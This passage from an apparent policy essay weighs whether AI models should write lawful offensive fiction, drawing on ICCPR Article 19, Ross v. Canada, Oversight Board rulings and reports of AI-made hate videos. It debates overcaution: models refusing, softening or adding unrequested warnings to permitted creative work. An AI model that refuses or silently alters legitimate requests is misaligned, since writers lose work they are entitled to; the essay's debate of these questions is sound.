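However, there may be no later decision about whether to publish. Somebody who wants to push a racist story through letterboxes needs only a printer, and someone with his own website needs no moderator's approval. Moving the limits to publication therefore works only for text that passes through a publisher or a platform. A defender of full compliance would have to answer that the police and the courts can deal with incitement once it happens, which is how most societies handle the misuse of typewriters and photocopiers.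 This answer is reasonable for a short story that somebody might misuse, but weaker for text whose only plausible use is to stir people up against their neighbours.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama do not go that far. They accept that a chatbot should refuse to write bomb-making manuals or plans for school shootings, and they separate "hard-core" hate speech, which aims to dehumanise or harm, from "soft" hate speech, which may cause pain but has no such aim. Their tests, which produced many refusals, used only the soft kind and asked for arguments and Facebook posts, not stories or poems. Applying their case to a fictional Klansman takes a further step. His words aim to dehumanise, but the novelist who invented him may have no wish to harm anyone. If the author's purpose decides the matter, as the distinction suggests, the Klansman's speech is either soft hate speech or not hate speech at all.

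They are also more relaxed about added framing than a strict defender of full compliance would be. When they asked chatbots for the arguments behind a controversial position, they accepted answers that came with warnings and rebuttals. They even accepted an answer from Pi, a chatbot made by Inflection, that had 55 words of arguments and 92 words on why those arguments were wrong. This makes sense for a request for information, since the reader still gets the arguments, but 92 words of rebuttal would ruin a satirical poem.

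In their summary of the report, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt (2024) complain that the debate about generative AI has focused on child abuse material and existential risk and neglected merely offensive content. *Speech in the Machine*, a 2023 paper by the writers' organisation PEN America, shares some of this worry. It welcomes AI models as a new outlet for artistic imagination and warns that efforts to rein them in could infringe free expression, mainly through authoritarian governments looking for a pretext or democratic ones regulating in haste. The paper is just as concerned that the same tools will make disinformation and online abuse easier. It supports caution about restrictions but stops well short of a rule that models should write whatever is lawful.

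Developers' own commitments also leave open whether a model should write lawful offensive fiction as asked. According to Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, Google has committed to respecting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties that implement it, and Anthropic drew on the Declaration in the 2023 "constitution" that guides its models. They found nothing similar from the other four companies they studied. Google's and Anthropic's commitments are to human rights in general, so a company could honour them and still believe that it, not the user, should decide how a fictional racist talks.

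### Bigots who speak in euphemisms

A second argument for full compliance is artistic and does not depend on any treaty: softening offensive material can change what a work means. Suppose a playwright asks for a scene set in the dressing room of an English football club in 1978, in which the other players abuse a young Black winger until he stops coming to training. If the model replaces the racist abuse with jokes about his haircut, he seems to give up his career over some teasing, and the play becomes about his sensitivity instead of the club's treatment of him.

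Here the milder language has changed the facts of the story in the abusers' favour. Concern for Black readers might have prompted the edit, but those readers now get a play in which racism looks like banter. By this argument, the 1963 sheriff's speech should also be written in full. Added balance weakens satire in a similar way. A song about a bishop who sells forgiveness by the kilo is unfair on purpose, and a last verse praising honest clergy would ruin it.

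Some alterations mislead readers more than others. Nineteenth-century novelists printed "d—n", and readers understood that the character had said "damn". A masked slur works in much the same way on the page, though an actor cannot speak it as written. A milder substitute damages the story more because nothing shows that the character said anything else.

The artistic argument is limited because many bigots are polite. A play about a golf club that has never admitted a Jewish member might be more accurate, and nastier, if nobody in it uses a crude word. A model that put slurs into that play would also misrepresent its subject. The argument therefore supports the playwright's choice of language, whether crude or polite, but gives no reason to prefer the coarser version when she has not chosen.

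### Suggestions from a co-writer and notes that the writer can delete

Human co-writers often tone down each other's work, and people rarely call this censorship. If a co-writer thinks the third slur in a dressing-room scene weakens the first two, they should say so. A model should be able to do the same.

PEN America compares one use of generative AI to looking for a better word in a thesaurus, and asks where the line between original and synthetic expression would then fall. If the model is like a thesaurus, leaving out offensive words makes it defective. If it is more like a co-writer, offering opinions is part of its job, but a co-writer normally argues for a change and then lets the playwright decide. A model can do the same by writing the scene as the playwright asked and remarking that it might be stronger with one slur than with three. This restricts nothing, whereas silently reducing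 the slurs to one makes the decision for her.

The co-writer comparison also shows a weakness in the claim that alteration is a restriction. Shin's painting and Macatė's book existed before anyone interfered with them, whereas a request to a model is usually a sentence or two that thousands of different scenes would satisfy. If the playwright asks only for "a tense scene in a dressing room", a version without slurs alters nothing, because she didn't ask for any. The objection applies to features that she asked for or that the request plainly implies, such as period abuse in a scene about period abuse. Much ordinary drafting falls between these cases, since the model has to choose some words and the writer can ask for different ones.

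A content note is easier to remove from a work than softened wording is to undo. Suppose the model writes the dressing-room scene in full, with one line above it saying that the scene contains racist language and offering to leave such notes out in future. The playwright can delete the note before anyone else reads the page, or keep it for the theatre's programme. The label on *Amber Heart* did its damage because it came between Macatė and her readers, and she could not remove it.

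The objection largely does not apply to a note like this, provided that the note describes the content neutrally and stays outside the text. It would apply if an app showed the model's stories directly to the public with a fixed warning on each, since the writer would then be in much the same position as Macatė. The wording matters even in a private draft. If a lesbian poet uses a reclaimed slur about herself and gets back a note about hateful content, she has been told something insulting about her own poem, and deleting the note does not undo that. Asking her first whether she wants a note for her readers would avoid the problem.

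An optional note does not prevent misuse, since a propagandist can delete it. It can still help a writer who wants to spare the audience an unpleasant surprise.

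## The view that some passages should be refused outright

People who think a model should refuse some requests point out that a propagandist can delete a content note, fill in a masked slur and cut a narrator's objection. They can accept the Article 19(3) test in full, because they think refusal is the least intrusive measure that works for some passages, such as the sheriff's leaflet.

A novelist writing about a village gang that wants to drive out the Roma families on one street might ask a model for the gang's song, with four rhyming verses and a chorus that tells listeners to burn the houses. People write songs to be memorised and sung elsewhere, so they are harder to contain than most prose. Someone who sings the chorus won't repeat a content note, and masking the slurs leaves the call to burn houses intact. The model could instead write a scene in which a Roma grandmother hears scraps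 of the song through a wall, and many novelists would be happy with that. If this novelist insists on the full lyrics, no milder measure is left, and the model must either write them or decline.

A model can decline to write the lyrics but still write the scene and tell the novelist that it has left out the full song, which is open partial compliance. Refusal of the whole request mostly arises when the dangerous passage is the entire work, as with a song, a short poem or a video a few seconds long. Some users also claim to be writing fiction as a pretext to get material they intend to use in earnest.

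### Passages that lose their frame

A hateful passage is often fiction or parody only because of its context, which can be lost when the passage is copied. On the night of 5 February 2026, President Trump's Truth Social account posted a 62-second video, nearly all of it about alleged tampering with voting machines. In the last two seconds, the faces of Barack and Michelle Obama appeared on primates' bodies. Reuters' *Trump shares racist video depicting Obamas as apes* (2026) described that clip as apparently AI-generated. Barrow and Boak (2026), in *Trump's racist post about Obamas is deleted after backlash*, traced it to a longer video by a conservative meme maker, which cast Trump as "King of the Jungle" and various Democrats as animals, including Joe Biden as a primate eating a banana.

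The White House press secretary defended the post by pointing to the longer parody. According to The New Republic's *Trump Posts Racist AI Video of Barack and Michelle Obama as Apes*, the full version showed Hillary Clinton as a boar and the Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries as a meerkat, but the clip Trump shared included neither. The clip therefore could not be defended as mocking everyone alike. The full parody may well have been racist too, since including Biden does not erase the history of comparing Black people to apes. The post stayed up for about 12 hours before the White House removed it and blamed a staffer.

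A fictional character can also be taken out of her original context without anyone copying a scene. Amelia is a purple-haired Goth schoolgirl in Pathways, a game that the British government funded to steer teenagers away from extremism. The game shows risky behaviour, such as joining banned groups, as a warning. The Star's *UK schoolgirl game character Amelia co-opted by far-right* (2026) reported that far-right users had put her into AI-generated videos that circulated in Europe and the United States. The founder of Shout Out UK, the non-profit that made the game, wrote in EDMO's *The monetisation of outrage* that this began after press coverage misrepresented the game. Within hours, Amelia was being used to spread antisemitic and Islamophobic tropes. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) later found her in videos alongside Danny Bones, another AI persona.

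Amelia is an awkward example for defenders of refusal because nobody would have wanted a model to refuse to help write an anti-extremism game. The hateful videos were new works, so a refusal could have helped only when those videos were being made.

In other cases the content is still presented as comedy, but this does not soften its message. Media Matters' *Racist AI-generated videos are the newest slop garnering millions of views* documented TikTok videos apparently made in 2025 with Veo 3, a Google model that generates clips of up to eight seconds from written requests. In the most popular, with 14.2 million views, two police officers are eating doughnuts when one announces that he has seen a Black person and opens fire. A clip with 5.3 million views shows a monkey running from a crashed car after a police chase. In another, with a million views, a man cheerfully narrates his day in a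 Nazi concentration camp like a video blogger.

The joke fits within the eight-second clip, so it stays intact when the clip is shared. Viewers understood the racist point. Under a video of monkeys climbing around an aeroplane, a comment that even AI had "black fatigue" drew more than 2,000 likes. Media Matters, a campaigning media watchdog, selected striking examples, so its figures do not measure how common such videos were. It inferred from the videos' watermarks, captions, length and visual errors that Veo 3 had produced them.

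Labels can fail in the same way. CyberWell, a non-profit that monitors online antisemitism, compiled 307 AI-made posts from January 2025 to February 2026 for *AI-Generated Antisemitism*. Together, the posts had more than 30 million views. Those that remained online typically relied on coded language, humour or disclaimers such as "#satire". The disclaimers may not be why they stayed up, because implicit posts are also harder to classify as violations. But the finding is a reason not to assume that added framing is harmless, since a satire label could help a propagandist's post get past a moderator even if it does nothing for a novelist's readers.

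This evidence is stronger for video than for written fiction. None of these cases involves a passage taken from a story written by a language model. An eight-second clip is also too short to include a surrounding scene, as a chapter can, though a determined reader may still be able to cut that scene away. The developer of a video generator therefore has a stronger case for refusing than the developer of a model that writes prose, although short verse is closer to video than prose is.

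### Harm that no single passage causes

A popular model that writes limericks portraying Jews as greedy for anyone who asks could produce thousands of them, and a Jewish teenager might see them in group chats, in comment threads and at school. One such limerick is unlikely to change how anybody treats their neighbours, so a developer that assesses each request separately will find each one harmless, even if together they make the teenager's life miserable. The Oversight Board has used similar reasoning about social media posts.

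The closest legal authority to this argument is the UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Malcolm Ross v. Canada* (2000). Ross taught remedial reading in New Brunswick from 1976 to 1991. In his own time, he published books and pamphlets alleging that Jewish leaders were part of an international conspiracy against Christianity. Nobody showed that he had raised these views in class. In 1988 a Jewish parent, David Attis, complained that the school board had condoned his views by failing to act.

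A board of inquiry heard two students describe repeated name-calling against Jewish pupils and swastikas carved into their desks. It found no direct evidence that Ross's writings had affected the schools, but thought it reasonable to anticipate that they had influenced some pupils' behaviour. It concluded that his statements had contributed over many years to a "poisoned environment".

Canada argued before the UN Human Rights Committee that moving Ross out of the classroom had not restricted his expression, since he could still publish his views while working elsewhere. The Committee found that losing a teaching position because of what he wrote was a restriction, which Canada had to justify under Article 19(3). It held that Canada had done so, accepting the inference about the poisoned environment and emphasising teachers' influence over young students.

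*Ross* supports the cumulative argument because the Committee did not require proof that a particular pamphlet had led to a particular swastika. That is a looser link than the "direct and immediate connection" in General Comment 34, which the Committee adopted later. However, Ross had written all the pamphlets himself, and he held a position of trust in the district where the children went to school. The limericks are requested by thousands of unconnected users, and a model that refuses a comic poet because of the total denies her a poem because of what strangers have requested. The best answer to this objection is that the model, unlike any of its users, produces all the limericks, so its developer can consider their combined effect.

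The order against Ross also shows how narrow a justified restriction may have to be. The board of inquiry ordered the school board to place him on unpaid leave for 18 months, give him a non-teaching job if one became available, and dismiss him if none did. It also ordered the school board to dismiss him at once if he ever again published anything that mentioned a Jewish or Zionist conspiracy. The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the first three measures but not the last, which it regarded as a permanent ban on his expression. Ross spent one week on leave before moving to a non-teaching post. The UN Human Rights Committee relied partly on that quick transfer when it found that the restriction went no further than necessary.

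For a model, the nearest equivalent is to restrict where it can write offensive text before restricting the text itself. A developer could make its homework app for twelve-year-olds decline racist comic verse while keeping its writing tool for adults more permissive. A rule that made every version refuse any text about a Jewish conspiracy would resemble the part of the order that the Supreme Court rejected. It would also block a novel about a family that falls apart because the father believes in such a conspiracy.

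The evidence that AI-made content adds up to a hostile environment mostly concerns its volume. i24NEWS's *AI generated 'rabbis' created to spread anti-semitic troupes on TikTok, study finds* covers a report by the Campaign Against Antisemitism on at least 49 accounts with AI-generated rabbis who repeat conspiracy theories about Jews. The accounts had more than 950,000 followers and over 10 million likes. They presented the rabbis as real people, so the content was never framed as fiction.

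There is less evidence about how this volume affects people. Axadle's *AI Clips Depicting Violent Vegetables on TikTok Could Radicalise Children* reports concerns from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, a research network. In one of the cartoons the network studied, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises that the Carrot State will rise again, echoing an Islamic State slogan. The researchers think part of the danger is that the clips get young viewers used to cruelty, a cumulative harm. They describe a "radicalising potential" but no children whom the clips had radicalised.

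*Governing Generative AI* (2026), the Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights' summary of a meeting with civil society experts, similarly says that AI-generated content contributes to real-life discrimination against women, migrants and LGBTI people, but it offers no measurements. The experts also wanted restrictions on AI use to be proportionate, not blanket measures. Someone who accepts both points could support refusing a narrow class of passages but would have trouble defending a ban on offensive verse.

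### Expression that states must prohibit

Article 20(2) of the ICCPR, which covers incitement, and Article 4 of the UN's treaty against racial discrimination, known as ICERD, both require states to ban some expression. Article 4 is broader on race. It requires states to make it an offence to spread "ideas based on racial superiority or hatred", and does not expressly require that anybody be likely to act on them. Supporters of refusal argue that if states must prohibit a text, a company can hardly be obliged to write it for a user.

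Canada made a version of this argument in *Ross*, saying that Ross's writings were incitement under Article 20(2) and that the Committee should therefore reject his complaint without considering its merits. The Committee had done that in an earlier case, *J.R.T. and W.G. v. Canada*, about recorded telephone messages that warned callers of "international Jewry". In *Ross*, it instead applied the Article 19(3) test and treated Canada's reliance on Article 20 as relevant to the result.

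A developer that calls a passage incitement therefore still has to ask whether a milder measure would work. Article 4 of ICERD has its own safeguard, which requires states to act with due regard to the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, including freedom of expression.

Both provisions also fit most fiction poorly. The gang's song is advocacy when the gang sings it, but the novelist may be writing the book to condemn the gang, and she has not disseminated the lyrics when they appear on her screen. The treaties support refusal much more strongly when the user wants the song for a real march rather than a novel, but even then they bind states, not developers.

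### How far a private draft travels

The main reply to the case for refusal is that a private chat has little reach, so limits should apply at publication. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt rely on the extent factor of the Rabat test, which covers the reach of speech, but they found that the other five factors did not so obviously change.

Platforms are an unreliable safeguard, however. In CyberWell's dataset, TikTok had removed 88.2% of the antisemitic posts and Meta 67%, but YouTube had removed only 28.1% and X 20%. Posts that glorified or incited violence often collected hundreds of thousands or even millions of views before they were removed. 404 Media's *AI-Generated YouTube Channel Uploaded Nothing But Videos of Women Being Shot* describes a channel of 27 Veo-made videos with more than 175,000 views. YouTube took the channel down after the reporters asked about it.

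Instagram's record is in dispute. The Nexus Project, which researches antisemitism, opened new accounts to test what the platform would recommend. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Instagram’s Algorithm Is Promoting Antisemitic Content, Report Finds* that the first result for "synagogue" on one account, with over a million views, was an AI-made rabbi welcoming the Antichrist. The Christian Century's *Instagram is rife with antisemitic content, report says* adds that the project cited an Anti-Defamation League study in which 93% of reported extremist content on Instagram stayed up. Meta replied that the project's report contained inaccuracies and that hateful conduct had not become more prevalent since 2025. The 93% is hard to reconcile with CyberWell's figure for Meta, but CyberWell's sample contained an unusual amount of violent material, which platforms tend to remove more readily.

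A small amount of hateful material can also attract a large share of attention. Lempkowicz (2026), in *Antisemitic content nearly seven times more likely to go viral*, reported on an advocacy group's sample of 1,960 videos from Instagram accounts that post clips. The 92 antisemitic videos were nearly seven times more likely than the others to be among an account's most viewed. The sample was not limited to AI-made videos.

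Even so, the model may not be the right place to intervene. Yeni Şafak's *Israel-linked operation spent millions on anti-Muslim disinformation* describes an advertising campaign that used AI-generated videos and a video game parody called "Grand Theft Qatar". Researchers estimated that the campaign spent $8.2 million and generated 800 million advertising exposures, not all of them for AI-made material. An organisation with that budget could pay people to write its parodies if a model refused. It needed the platforms for distribution, and Meta's enforcement in May 2024 interrupted the campaign only until November.

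The dispute over extent is easier to resolve for particular requests than for models in general. When someone asks for a page of a novel, nothing suggests that the page will circulate on its own, so its limited reach counts in favour of writing it. But a user who asks for thirty racist jokes to use as TikTok captions has said that they are meant for publication, so the developer has no reason to treat them as a private draft or to rely on TikTok to catch them all.

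The song about the Roma families is harder to judge because the user may not mention publication. If the village and the street are invented, the full lyrics threaten nobody in particular, and a developer could reasonably let the model write them for the chapter. If the street is real, a single copy may be enough to endanger its residents if it reaches the wrong person, so the small audience of a private chat does little to protect them. The model should then decline to write the full lyrics and offer the scene instead.

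## Whether a model's refusal restricts anyone's expression

All three views assume that a developer has to justify a refusal. A sceptic could reject that assumption, which would make it unnecessary to ask whether a milder measure would have worked. Suppose a playwright is writing about her grandfather, who joined a fascist party in the 1930s. She asks a model to write the antisemitic toast he gave at his daughter's wedding, and the model declines. She can still write the toast herself without being arrested, so it is fair to ask whether the refusal has restricted her expression.

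### Reasons to think that a refusal restricts nobody

The simplest argument that a model's refusal doesn't restrict anyone's expression is that the ICCPR binds states. South Korea used force when it convicted Hak-Chul Shin and confiscated a painting he had already made, whereas a company that declines to write a toast uses no force and takes nothing away.

The playwright can also write the toast herself, pay someone else to write it, or ask another model. Similarly, a pamphleteer turned away by one of a town's dozen printers can go to another.

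Developers can also claim freedom of expression. A ghostwriter who declines to write a fascist's memoirs has not censored him, and a developer may see its model's refusals the same way. American law offers some support for this view. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court found that online platforms make expressive choices when they decide which users' posts to display and in what order, and that the First Amendment protects those choices (Bassini 2025, *Speech without a Speaker*). Composing a text seems closer to authorship than ranking other people's posts does.

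Finally, the model's text may not be anyone's speech. In a remark that Ruth Green reported, a Polish government minister said that free speech is a right of people and not of AI. The law professor Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, makes a detailed argument to this effect about the First Amendment. He considers everyone who might be speaking when a model writes something, and rules them all out:

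- The model has no constitutional rights.
- The developer built it to express almost anything, cannot predict what it will write and would reject many of the opinions it produces. Its output is no more the developer's speech than a child's speech is her parents'.
- The user wanted something she had not already thought of, so the answer is not her speech either.
- The company that owns the model has speech rights only through the people in it, and none of them is speaking.

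If Salib is right, the playwright's toast would have been nobody's speech, and the refusal restricted nobody's speech.

Salib's conclusion is narrower than his title suggests, though. He was defending government safety laws, such as limits on outputs that help with cyberattacks or new viruses. He accepts that people have a First Amendment interest in listening to a source that has no rights, and in using tools that help them speak, including models that edit or brainstorm. A "legitimate" and "bona fide" government interest is enough to justify a law that burdens such listening, while a law that burdens the tools has to pass a stricter test. The playwright is a listener, a tool user or both, so she has a First Amendment interest even on Salib's account, but his account covers restrictions by the US government, not by a developer.

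The sceptic also has trouble combining Salib's argument with the ghostwriter comparison, because the first implies that the toast would have been nobody's speech and the second that it would have been the developer's. A sceptic can avoid this contradiction by comparing the developer to a printer, who may turn away a job without being its author. However, the printer's freedom to refuse doesn't show that the customer loses nothing when the job is refused.

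Bassini answers the missing-speaker argument by focusing on the listener. He points out that copyright requires a human author, but argues that speech can be protected without a human speaker. This only partly helps the playwright, because Bassini thinks the best reason to protect machine-made text is suspicion of government control, and the refusal to write her toast did not come from a government.

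An American court addressed part of this dispute in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The defendants argued that users had a right to receive the chatbot's output. Huq (2026) reports in *When AI Speaks, Can Its Developer Claim Freedom of Expression?* that the court held in May 2025 that the defendants could assert this right on their users' behalf, but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants invoked the right to avoid liability, which is very different from a user asserting it against the company. Still, a developer that has argued in court that its users have a right to the model's output will find it awkward to claim that a user loses nothing when the model refuses.

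### The right to seek and receive what a model writes

The claim that a model's outputs are nobody's speech is weaker under Article 19 than under the First Amendment. Article 19 expressly protects the freedom to seek and receive information, so it does not obviously require the source of that information to hold rights. At a symposium summarised by The Future of Free Speech (2023), the researcher Joan Barata called the application of Article 19 to generative AI unexplored territory, but thought the article most likely protects AI-generated content.

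Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, likewise argues that individuals have a right to seek and receive information of any kind, including what a model generates. If they share an output as part of their own speech, they also have a right to impart it. A government that restricts outputs must therefore meet the conditions in Article 19(3).

Aswad uses weaker language about companies, saying that those providing general-purpose AI services "should" respect freedom of expression in their operations. This is the language of the non-binding Guiding Principles. Because the statement refers to general-purpose services, a maths tutoring app could presumably refuse the playwright's request without much explanation.

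These rights apply most clearly when a government causes the refusal. Suppose a state fines developers whose models mock the national religion, and the models then refuse to write satire about it. The state has restricted what people can seek and receive, and must justify the restriction, even though a company's software delivered the refusal. The example is realistic. Tech Policy Press' *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* notes that governments have often invoked public order and the accuracy of information to restrict social and political expression online. The user may not be able to tell whether a refusal reflects a law or the company's own preferences.

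Aswad's argument is harder to apply when a company refuses on its own account, because no output exists yet. A right to receive information usually protects people from somebody who comes between them and a willing source. A reader, for example, has no right to a column that a journalist decides not to write. The right to impart information seems even less relevant, since the playwright can't share a toast that nobody has written.

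The playwright was arguably exercising her right to seek when she typed the request, but freedom to ask does not guarantee an answer. A better argument is that the model is a tool for a play she is already writing and intends to share. She has written two acts and needs the toast for the third, so the refusal makes the play harder to finish, which affects her ability to impart it. This reasoning applies much less to a man who wants a dirty limerick only for his own amusement, because he isn't making or sharing anything.

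### European guidance on filters and guardrails

The Council of Europe, which drew up the European Convention on Human Rights, has addressed developers' restrictions more directly. Its steering committee on media and information society adopted the *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) at its meeting of 3 to 5 December 2025, subject to editorial revision. The *Guidance Note on the implications of Generative AI for Freedom of Expression* (2026), dated 10 March 2026, was on the agenda for 8 April 2026 of the Ministers' Deputies, who represent the member states. The note is addressed mainly to governments and creates no binding obligations of its own. It concerns Article 10 of the European Convention, not the ICCPR.

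According to a Council of Europe note, the filters and guardrails that developers put on a model can amount to content moderation. If the design is disproportionate, they risk becoming undue influence, manipulation or, "in the worst case, censorship". The note says that fine-tuning guardrails and filters "can cause unjustified interference with the right to freedom of expression". Harm is especially likely where moderation is automated, runs without human oversight and misses context, for example in "artistic expression, parody or satire". The note also says that inadequate moderation can help discrimination and hate speech spread.

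The Council of Europe, a human rights body, describes private design choices as possible interferences with expression, which challenges the sceptic's view that a model's refusal restricts no one's expression. However, it does not treat every refusal as an interference. It acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights has not yet ruled on generative AI, and that people still debate whether AI-assisted expression should have the same protection as human expression.

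It suggests four considerations for deciding:

1. whether an individual directed the expression or a system produced it more or less automatically;
2. how developers designed the technology, and why;
3. the substance of what the person is conveying;
4. how closely the output follows what the user intended.

By these criteria, the playwright has a stronger claim to protection than someone who types "write something racist", because she knows what her grandfather believed and the purpose of the toast in the third act. The note offers little help in weighing her claim against the interests of the people the toast insults, because it excludes the prohibition of discrimination from its scope.

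### Whether the user can get the text elsewhere

Human rights bodies, unlike the sceptic, have not treated the availability of substitutes as decisive. Canada argued that Malcolm Ross could still publish his views after he left the classroom, and Lithuania could point to an edition of *Amber Heart* that carried no warning. In both cases the adjudicators still found a restriction and went on to ask whether the state could justify it. States have duties that a shopkeeper or a software company does not, but the cases suggest that substitutes affect how serious a restriction is, not whether there is one.

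For some people, writing the passage themselves is an excellent substitute for using a model. An experienced dramatist can write a fascist's wedding toast in an afternoon, and may well write a better one than a model would. But the Council of Europe observes that generative AI can help people overcome obstacles of language, style and technical know-how, and that it particularly benefits people with disabilities. An amateur writing in her third language may have no comparable substitute.

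Another model helps only if it does not refuse the same request. Even then, switching can be difficult for a novelist who has spent months with a service that stores her drafts and details about her characters. The Council of Europe notes that users can't currently transfer such a history smoothly to a competitor. It regards open-source models as a possible alternative, but warns that they carry risks if nobody vets or maintains them.

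The availability of substitutes also weakens the case for refusing. If the playwright can get her toast written elsewhere in five minutes, a propagandist can get his material the same way, and the refusal has protected hardly anyone. A developer that cites easy substitutes to show that a refusal doesn't burden writers must also account for them when it claims that the refusal keeps people safe.

A supporter of refusal might respond to this problem by pointing to quantity. A writer who needs one toast can manage without the model, but someone who wants four thousand variations on it for comment threads can't write them all by hand. A refusal could therefore hinder the propagandist far more than the writer. This argument supports limits on bulk requests better than it supports refusing to write one scene, and it still depends on other models refusing the bulk requests too.

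### Three claims about the Article 19(3) test

Arguments about refusals often run together three claims:

1. A refusal violates the ICCPR.
2. A refusal affects a right that companies should respect.
3. The Article 19(3) test is a useful discipline for developers, whatever the law says.

A model's refusal does not violate the Covenant in the ordinary case, where a private developer follows its own rules. A state could violate it by ordering the refusal, by running the model that refuses, or by neglecting its duty to protect people from undue private interference, a duty that Wisniak also finds in Article 19. A single refusal would hardly prove such a violation. Users have not had reliable success with similar arguments against social media companies. Bassini reports that national courts in Europe have no consistent approach to whether users can invoke freedom of expression against platforms,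 and that US courts have declined to treat platforms as state actors.

It is easier to defend the claim that a refusal affects a right that companies should respect, because this claim doesn't require the Covenant to bind the developer. It requires only that companies have a responsibility to respect human rights and that the refusal makes some difference to what people can seek, receive or impart. Aswad supports the general principle, as does the Council of Europe, which expects companies to exercise due diligence to avoid causing or contributing to human rights harms. The playwright's case probably qualifies, while the breakfast limerick barely does. Even in the playwright's case, the developer has done nothing wrong if it can justify the refusal.

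People can easily confuse these claims. Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI Developers Should Commit to Free Speech and Access to Information* objects that the chatbot Pi bans content that may spread misinformation, although human rights standards generally protect such content. That objection works only if the standards that limit what a state may ban should also apply to a company's own product. Many people think they should, but that view needs a separate argument.

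A developer can use the Article 19(3) test to check its model's refusals without deciding whether they restrict anyone's expression. Before its model refuses a kind of request, the developer could ask whether it has published the rule, whom the refusal protects and whether something milder would do. Refusals that fail this test are probably bad ones even if no right is involved, so someone who doubts that refusals restrict expression can accept the test too. However, a developer that adopts the test voluntarily can abandon it when it becomes inconvenient, and a refused user then has no grounds for complaint beyond the developer's own promises.

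None of the three views about how a model should respond needs the claim that a refusal violates the Covenant.

| View | What it needs | What remains if the sceptic is right |
|---|---|---|
| Lesser measures must come before refusal | A corporate responsibility, if developers *must* try them; the test as a discipline, if they would only be wise to | Advice that developers may ignore |
| The model should write lawful offensive fiction as asked | A corporate responsibility broad enough to cover a masked slur or an unwanted preface | The artistic argument against softening |
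| The model should refuse some passages outright | Nothing, to permit those refusals; a responsibility or a discipline, to keep them few | Freedom to refuse anything at all |

The sceptic's argument that a refusal restricts nobody's expression weakens the case for full compliance the most. If declining to write the whole toast restricts nobody, masking one word of it hardly can. The argument does less damage to the case for outright refusal, but it permits more refusals than most supporters of that case want. A developer that owes nobody a justification may refuse the limerick about the bishop as well as the song about burning Roma houses.

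### What would settle the question

A court or treaty body could settle part of the dispute, depending on the case. The UN Human Rights Committee hears complaints against states, so a refused user would have to complain about a government. If a government had ordered models to refuse satire about its president, the Committee could decide that Article 19 covers AI outputs without ruling on private refusals. To get a ruling on private refusals, the user would have to argue that a state failed to protect her from a developer, and her case would be stronger in a country where one service dominates. The European Court of Human Rights could consider a similar argument under Article 10 of the European Convention. An American ruling that outputs are speech would not settle what Article 19 means.

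The Human Rights Committee could answer the question in a new general comment, without waiting for a suitable complaint. General Comment 34 dates from 2011, long before people used chatbots to write for them. A new comment could state whether asking a model for a text counts as seeking information, and what governments should do when private companies' models refuse. It would not bind companies, but it would clarify the right they are expected to respect under the Guiding Principles.

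Researchers could test how much a refusal hinders people. They could collect several hundred creative requests that one model had refused, ask people to obtain an equivalent text by any lawful means, and record how many succeeded, how long they took and how good the results were. Experienced writers, beginners and people working in a second language should form separate groups, because an average could hide large differences between them. Another group could try to obtain the same material in bulk, as a propagandist would. If beginners mostly gave up while the bulk group succeeded within the hour, refusal would be burdening the wrong people. The opposite result would support the sceptic's view that writers lose little, and would give developers a better reason to refuse.

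## When the Oversight Board has preferred warning screens to removal

A developer that wants to apply the Article 19(3) test to its model can look at how the Oversight Board has applied it to Meta. The Board has repeatedly favored putting a warning screen on posts that Meta had deleted. People who think a model should try lesser measures before refusing can cite those rulings, but most concern disturbing pictures of real events. The Board has often accepted removal when a post attacked people for their race or ethnicity, and in two of those cases it concluded that a warning screen would not have adequately protected the people targeted.

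### What the Board can order

The Oversight Board explained in *Footage of Moscow Terrorist Attack* (2024) that when Meta applies a warning screen with an age limit, users under 18 cannot see the post, everyone else has to click through to see it, and Meta stops recommending it to people who do not follow the account.

Since October 2022, the Board has been able to make binding rulings on whether a post should carry a warning screen. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding A Photo of an Individual Killed* (2022) explains that the Board can do this when it decides that a post should stay up or be restored. Meta adds that screens are for material that complies with its rules but may still disturb people, and that they are meant to give viewers control, not to punish creators. Screens still disadvantage creators, since Meta's own tests showed less engagement with sensitive posts behind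 them.

The Oversight Board sets out its general approach most fully in *Reasonable, proportionate and effective?* (October 2025), a paper on the EU's Digital Services Act. The Act requires very large platforms and search engines to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to reduce the risks their services create, but it does not define those words. The Board proposes defining them with the Article 19(3) test. It interprets necessity as requiring the least intrusive means, and gives limiting a post's reach as an example of a milder measure than removal. It also warns that an effective measure can still fail the test.

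According to the paper, the Board wants companies to check a rule against a sample of individual cases as well as the overall risk, because a rule that seems proportionate in general can still produce bad results in some cases. An AI developer could sample a hundred story requests that its model refused and ask, for each one, whether a milder response would have been enough.

The Board is also exploring whether a service may restrict speech for reasons connected with its purpose, even if Article 19(3) does not list them. Google, for example, argues that Maps can be stricter than Search because people use Maps for accurate information about places. The Board's initial view is that such a restriction should match what users reasonably expect, appear clearly in the service's rules, avoid discrimination and be the least intrusive one available. A spelling app for primary schools could probably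 refuse to write a dirty limerick on this basis, but a company that sells its model as a tool for novelists would find the same refusal harder to justify.

### Footage of attacks and other graphic images

On 22 March 2024, gunmen killed at least 143 people at Crocus City Hall, a Moscow concert venue. Two Facebook users shared a bystander's video of the attack, one with prayers for the victims and the other saying that the world has no place for terrorism. A third posted a still image of the attack with news of the death toll and a message of support for the Russian people. Meta removed all three posts because its rules prohibited any footage showing the moment of such an attack on visible victims, even in posts that condemned the attack.

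The Board agreed that the posts broke the rule but told Meta to restore them behind warning screens. The majority saw no clear risk that the posts would radicalise anyone. Each post condemned the attack or sympathised with the victims, who were visible but hard to identify. The majority also considered that people in Russia had few independent sources of news. The minority would have kept the posts down to protect the privacy and dignity of the victims and their families. It noted that news organisations had covered the attack widely, and that users could have discussed it without showing the most graphic moments. A developer could use the same argument to leave a racist tirade out of a story, since a novelist can often show that a character is racist without one.

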